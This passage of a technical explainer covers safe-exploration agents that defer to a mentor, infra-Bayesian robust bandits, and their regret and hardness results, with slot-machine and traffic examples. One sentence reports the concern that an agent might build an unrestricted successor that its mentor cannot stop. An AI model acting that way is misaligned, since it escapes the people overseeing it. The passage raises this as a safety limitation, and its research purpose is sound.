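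Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result for events that have never happened before. For a wide class of such events E, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least:

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ. The proof uses a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens and gives only rewards of 0 afterwards. The twin's prior probability is c_E times that of the true world, and no evidence from before E can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the twin among its models, and causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

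The robust agent avoided a safe arm because of this same inability to separate two worlds. Cohen and Hutter use that inability as protection, since it works even against disasters the designers never thought of. But the required β can be extreme. If the true world has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and its twin is a thousand times less likely, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, to raise the probability of the true world.

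The guarantees also put no limit on how long learning takes. Cohen and Hutter's example of the random margin is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the trap machine's rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the arms is only 0.0004, so the agent would ask for help about once in 5,000 rounds and would need about 400,000 rounds to see 77 pulls by the mentor. A designer could choose margins that are usually much smaller, but the general method would still be intractable unless the set of models is very simple. It also assumes that the set contains the true world, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid.

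### Caution with a single prior

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar protection without applying the worst-case rule to a set of models. Its agent has a single prior that allows rewards as low as −L, although the real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The agent learns to expect good rewards from familiar behaviour, but still believes that anything new might lead to −L.

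In this design, favourable evidence about familiar options makes the agent warier of new ones. Suppose L is 999, and a new action would pay 1 in every round unless it leads to −999 forever. An agent that expects 0.3 per round from familiar options should try the new action if the chance of disaster is below 0.07%. An agent that expects 0.9 has less to gain, so it should try the action only if the chance is below 0.01%.

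A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. It also takes over at random for exploration, with a probability that falls from 10% in round 1,000 to 1% in round 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's shortfall relative to its best mentor grows only slightly faster than the number of rounds to the power 2/3. If L is large enough, the agent is also never the first to cause an event that a short program can recognise. Each extra bit of program length doubles the L needed.

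The ideal version of this agent is not computable. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that an approximation will make the same decision about deferring if the estimated value is far enough from the threshold. The required distance grows with L + 1, so an L of 999 multiplies small errors in the agent's probabilities by 1,000. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which the mentor may be unable to stop.

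### What the mentor has to know

Plaut and colleagues avoid a prior over whole worlds by assuming that what the agent learns in one situation is a fair guide to similar ones. Their agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that both the number of times it asks and the amount by which it falls short of the mentor grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even if some mistakes are permanent.

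Learning can still be slow if situations differ in many ways. The bound on the shortfall grows as the number of rounds raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The power is 0.75 for one dimension and about 0.95 for ten.

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. On the trap machine, a mentor who also avoids the better arm can only teach the agent to earn 0.3 per round. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge a similar limit in their own agent, which can't tell good novelty from bad and may never achieve something that its mentors can't.

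Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible even with an imperfect mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. On the trap machine, such a mentor would sometimes pull the better arm in a safe world but never in a risky one. The mentor would therefore have to know already whether the arm was safe.

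## Slot machines whose worst case must be learned

Aryal and colleagues' agent knew from the start how little each arm could pay, so it had nothing useful to learn. More often, an agent would have to find this out. Kosoy designed robust bandits, earlier called imprecise bandits, for this situation. The agent learns the limits on what an adversary can do and guards against anything the adversary might do within them.

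### Hypotheses that leave room for an adversary

The agent starts with a class of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis h assigns every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. A round has three steps:

1. The agent picks an arm.
2. An adversary, who knows the pick and everything that happened earlier, chooses any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm.
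3. The agent sees an outcome from that distribution and gets a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The true hypothesis h* stays the same throughout, so the agent can learn about it. The adversary's choices need not follow any pattern. In symbols, the guaranteed value of a hypothesis and the agent's regret against the true one over T rounds are:

$$V_h=\max_x\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r],\qquad R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

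A class of hypotheses is learnable if some policy keeps this regret growing more slowly than T, whichever hypothesis is true.

The theory handles misspecification by allowing hypotheses that describe the machine only partially. The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but one like "Arm 1 pays at least half the time" can be true even of a machine that is far too complicated to model.

### Optimism between hypotheses, caution within them

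Suppose arm 2 pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, as before, and there are two hypotheses about arm 1:

- Hypothesis A: Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The best guarantee is then 0.4, from arm 2.
- Hypothesis B: Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The best guarantee is then 0.5, from arm 1.

Hypothesis A on its own describes the machines in Aryal and colleagues' experiment. An agent that merged A and B into one set would behave as if only A were possible and pull arm 2 forever. If B were true, the agent could lose 0.1 per round.

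A learner can instead be optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what will happen under it. It starts by assuming B, which has the higher guaranteed value, and pulls arm 1. In a game of 10,000 rounds, it might switch permanently to arm 2 once its wins on arm 1 fall 200 short of half its pulls.

If B is true, this happens by bad luck in fewer than one game in 2,900, so the learner's expected regret is less than one win. If A is true, the adversary does the most damage by setting arm 1 to 0.3 from the start. The learner then leaves arm 1 after about 1,000 pulls, with about 100 fewer wins than arm 2 guarantees.

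If A is true but arm 1 keeps paying at least half the time, the learner never discovers its mistake. This doesn't hurt the learner, because it earns at least 0.5 per round and its benchmark is only 0.4. The adversary can hurt the learner only by revealing that B is false.

The table gives the average reward per round that each policy guarantees over 10,000 rounds:

| Policy | If A is true | If B is true |
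|---|---|---|
| Always pull arm 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Optimistic learner | 0.390 | 0.500 |
| Exp3 | 0.369 | 0.469 |
| Benchmark: guaranteed value of the true hypothesis | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The optimistic learner gives up 0.01 per round under A for a chance to gain 0.1 under B. It guarantees more than Exp3 does because it uses the ranges.

As with the machine that might hide a disaster, this only makes sense if the agent can afford the test.

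### Too many arms to try one by one

For two slot machines, Exp3 would be good enough. The framework is more useful when there are infinitely many arms and a small change of arm may cause a large change in the outcome. One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can change daily for any reason, including the timing of the lights.

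The agent wants to minimise the time drivers spend waiting at red lights. It can learn the two fixed quantities, which determine how much green time each road should get. It can't learn the split, but it can use the same timings at both junctions so that the total wait doesn't depend on where the residents go. No other arrangement has a better worst case.

Kosoy's algorithm for such problems keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the results so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome allows it to narrow the set substantially. Its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound also depends on the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, but not on the number of arms.

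In the traffic example, each hypothesis is a pair of equations, such as "trips to the beach and trips to the cinema add up to this number". Hypotheses A and B are inequalities, which can be much harder to learn from rewards alone when there are many arms. For a family of hypotheses that are nearly inequalities, Kosoy proves that regret must grow at least as fast as T to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1), where D is the number of dimensions needed to describe an arm. With 21 dimensions, the power is 0.9, so the agent would learn very slowly.

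### Counting an outcome as possible once it has happened

Kosoy's thesis leaves open how much computing time the learner needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for one class of problems. The arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both arm and outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcomes the adversary can choose. The set of solutions must also pass well inside the ball of outcomes.

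Their simpler "warm-up" algorithm builds up a picture of what the adversary can do. It stores this picture as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of arm-outcome pairs. A pair inside the ellipsoid counts as possible. At first, the ellipsoid is so small that no outcome counts as possible for any arm. The algorithm divides the game into blocks of n rounds and does the following in each block:

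1. It looks for an arm with no possible outcomes. If there is one, it plays that arm for the whole block to learn about it.
2. If every arm has some possible outcomes, it calculates each arm's worst reward over them and plays the arm for which this is highest.
3. At the end of the block, it averages the outcomes it saw.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

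The algorithm is optimistic because it ignores bad outcomes until there is evidence for them. It is also cautious, because once an outcome counts as possible, it assumes the adversary may choose it again at any time. The equations are linear, so the algorithm can combine observations from different arms to infer what is possible on arms it has never played.

The ellipsoid has to grow slowly because each outcome is noisy. Averaging over n rounds reduces the noise to about 1/√n, so the ellipsoid never differs from what the adversary can really do by much more than that.

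To see why regret stays low, consider a block that doesn't change the ellipsoid. The average outcome was already among those the agent had allowed for, so the reward was at least as high as the worst case it had calculated. That worst case was at most about 1/√n below the true guaranteed value, so all such blocks together cost about T/√n. In a block that does change the ellipsoid, the agent may lose a fixed amount in every round, or about n in total. But each change increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of changes grows only with the logarithm of n. Apart from logarithmic factors, total regret is therefore at most about:

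$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}$$

The best choice of n is about T to the power 2/3, which gives regret of the same order. In a game of a million rounds, each block would last 10,000 rounds, and both terms would equal 10,000.

The algorithm may never learn everything about the adversary. Kosoy and Pathak point out that it doesn't need to learn about outcomes the adversary never uses. Similarly, with the two slot machines, the learner could keep believing B as long as arm 1 paid well.

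### Stopping early after a surprise

The warm-up algorithm wastes time because it finishes every block, even if the first few results are far worse than it thought possible. Kosoy and Pathak's main algorithm checks the average after every round. It replaces the sharp boundary between possible and impossible outcomes with a penalty p, which grows as an outcome moves away from what the agent has seen. It then plays the arm x with the highest score:

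$$\min_{y}\big[\,r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\,\big]$$

The minimum covers every outcome y in the ball, but an unfamiliar outcome lowers an arm's score only if it is bad enough to outweigh the penalty. The agent keeps playing the arm until the number of rounds in the block, multiplied by the penalty for the average outcome so far, reaches 1. The block therefore ends after a few rounds if the average is very surprising, and lasts much longer if it is only slightly surprising.

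Each block now adds about λ to the regret, however long it lasts, and the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T. Each round also adds about 1/λ. Setting λ to the square root of T balances the two, so total regret grows with the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3, so for a million rounds the main term falls from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which researchers had already proved this limit. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

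The remaining difficulty is choosing the arm with the best worst case, which requires solving a minimisation inside a maximisation. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique in optimisation, to turn the inner minimisation into a maximisation as well. This leaves a single quadratic problem with a small, fixed number of constraints. An existing method solves it in polynomial time, so the computing time grows only as a power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds.

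### Small changes that make the problem hard

This result depends on the balls being round. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It becomes NP-hard if:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list.
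- The arms form a general shape with flat faces.
- The equations multiply three unknowns together instead of two.

In another example from Kosoy's thesis, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs each month and sees which of three symptoms the patient has. The outcomes are the eight combinations of symptoms, and the adversary picks probabilities for them. The set of all probability distributions over these outcomes is a simplex, which is a natural case.

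For the simplex, the proof uses MAX-CUT, the well-known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Kosoy and Pathak turn any network into a robust bandit whose guaranteed value is proportional to the square root of that maximum number of links. An agent that could quickly learn to earn nearly the guaranteed value could therefore solve MAX-CUT.

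In this construction, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis, so the difficulty comes from the worst-case rule rather than from learning. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which choosing is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard. These results concern the hardest cases as problems grow large, so they don't show that a typical problem with eight outcomes is infeasible.

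### From single choices to whole policies

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to problems with many steps. An "arm" can be a policy for a whole episode, and an "outcome" can be everything that happens during it. One of the paper's examples is a household robot. The robot can use ordinary probabilities to describe fairly well how objects move, but it can only give a range for what people will do, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot did last time.

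Suppose an episode has H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions. Appel and Kosoy prove that regret after T episodes can be as low as about:

$$H\sqrt{S^3A\,T}$$

The best earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. For linear robust bandits, the new bound grows in direct proportion to the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, while Kosoy's original bound grew with the square of that number. Unlike Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm, the new algorithm may need an impractical amount of computing time.

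Their algorithm gets its forecasts from an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the forecasts stray too far from what that hypothesis allows. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever. The forecasts therefore can't conflict with a true hypothesis for long.

The market also needs a pessimist, who profits when the forecasts are too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7. The arm pays 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The bettor for the true hypothesis can't profit from correcting this forecast, because 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis. The agent would then be relying on a higher reward than it gets.

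Appel and Kosoy also give a test for whether a class of hypotheses is learnable. It measures how much an agent might be losing under hypotheses it can't yet tell apart from its current forecasts. If this loss falls at least as fast as some power of the forecasting error, and the forecasts improve fast enough, the class is learnable. If the loss falls more slowly than every power, no policy can keep regret below T raised to a fixed power less than 1.

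One argument for the weaker benchmark comes from an earlier result about problems with many steps. In some of these problems, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, but an agent can still learn to earn the guaranteed value.

### Why only the hypotheses get probabilities

The bounds above hold for every hypothesis in the class, so they don't need a prior. Infra-Bayesianism also allows a prior ζ over hypotheses. The agent then chooses the policy π with the highest value of:

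$$\sum_h \zeta(h)\,\min_{\text{adversary}}\mathbb{E}\big[\text{total reward of }\pi\text{ under }h\big]$$

Over 10,000 rounds, always pulling arm 2 guarantees 4,000 wins under either hypothesis. The optimistic learner guarantees about 3,900 under A and 5,000 under B, so it scores higher if B has a probability above about 9%. With a million rounds, and a stopping margin of 2,000 wins instead of 200, a probability of about 1% is enough. This illustrates a general theorem that an agent that is optimal under this rule will learn a countable class of hypotheses as its horizon grows, if the class is learnable and the prior gives each hypothesis a positive probability.

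It may seem odd to give B a probability but refuse to give one to the rates that B allows, since anyone who can say that B is 10% likely can presumably also say something about whether arm 1 will pay 0.5 or 0.7.

One answer is that the prior is a way of setting priorities. If an agent's average regret under the prior is at most 100 wins, its regret under a hypothesis with probability 1/10 is at most 1,000. With a prior that favours simple hypotheses, the agent must therefore get good results sooner when a simple hypothesis is true, and has more time to learn a complicated one. The theory also lets an agent use a set of priors if it doesn't want to commit to one.

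This is a reasonable account of what the prior does, but the agent's behaviour depends heavily on how someone writes down the hypotheses. The agent tries arm 1 if A and B are separate hypotheses, but never does if someone merges them into one. Epstein and Schneider's model left open a similar choice between what the agent tries to learn and what it assumes may change every round.

The agent could instead average over the range in each hypothesis. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 14), Kosoy objects that this would bring back the Bayesian problem, because the agent would have guarantees only for environments that match its prior. For example, suppose B is true, and the adversary always sets arm 1 to 0.5 and arm 2 to 0.4. An agent that replaces each range with its midpoint expects 0.6 from arm 2 under both hypotheses, and expects 0.5 from arm 1 under A and 0.6 under B. It therefore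 pulls arm 2 and earns 0.4. No run of losses can lower its forecast for arm 2, because both hypotheses give that arm the same fixed rate. The optimistic learner would earn 0.5.

A Bayesian could avoid this trap by adding a hypothesis that arm 2 steadily pays 0.4. As with the coin of unknown bias, the argument for using sets is stronger when there are too many possible patterns to add one at a time.

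### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The charge of paranoia also applies to robust bandits, because events outside an agent's control are usually more like random noise than the work of an enemy. Someone who guesses at random on a test with five options per question gets about 20% right, but in the worst case gets 0%.

Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't know. Any of us might have a stroke in the next few seconds, and an agent that treated this as certain could never plan anything. But one of the agent's hypotheses can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke. If that hypothesis is true, the agent can learn it and plan accordingly. It could likewise learn that at least 20% of random guesses are right.

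This answers the complaint if the agent has a suitable hypothesis and can learn it from the evidence. It doesn't help an agent whose only hypothesis about the test is that anything could happen. Also, the limits in these examples are inequalities, which can be hard to learn in problems with many dimensions.

### Luck the agent may ignore

An agent can have low regret in a robust bandit and still miss good opportunities. Suppose B is true and arm 1 pays 0.5, but arm 2 happens to pay 0.8 throughout. The optimistic learner stays with arm 1 and wins about 5,000 of 10,000 rounds, about 3,000 fewer than it would have won with arm 2. Its regret is still zero, because B guarantees only 0.5. Exp3 would win at least 7,690 rounds.

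Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis must still exploit some kinds of luck. Several hypotheses may be true of the same events, and the agent has to earn roughly the highest value that any of them guarantees. If arm 1 never falls below 0.5, for example, A and B both fit what happens, so the agent must earn about 0.5 even if the adversary could have gone lower.

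A designer can therefore make the agent test for a particular kind of good luck by adding a hypothesis about it. Suppose hypothesis C is that arm 2 always pays 0.8. The learner would then start with arm 2 and stay there as long as it paid about that much. If B were true and arm 2 paid only 0.4, the learner would need about 500 pulls to fall 200 wins short of what C predicts. Over those pulls, it would get about 50 fewer wins than B guarantees.

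Adding the steady 0.7 model to Aryal and colleagues' set made no difference, but adding it as a separate hypothesis would make one. The agent would try arm 1 first and stay with it if that arm kept winning 70% of the time.
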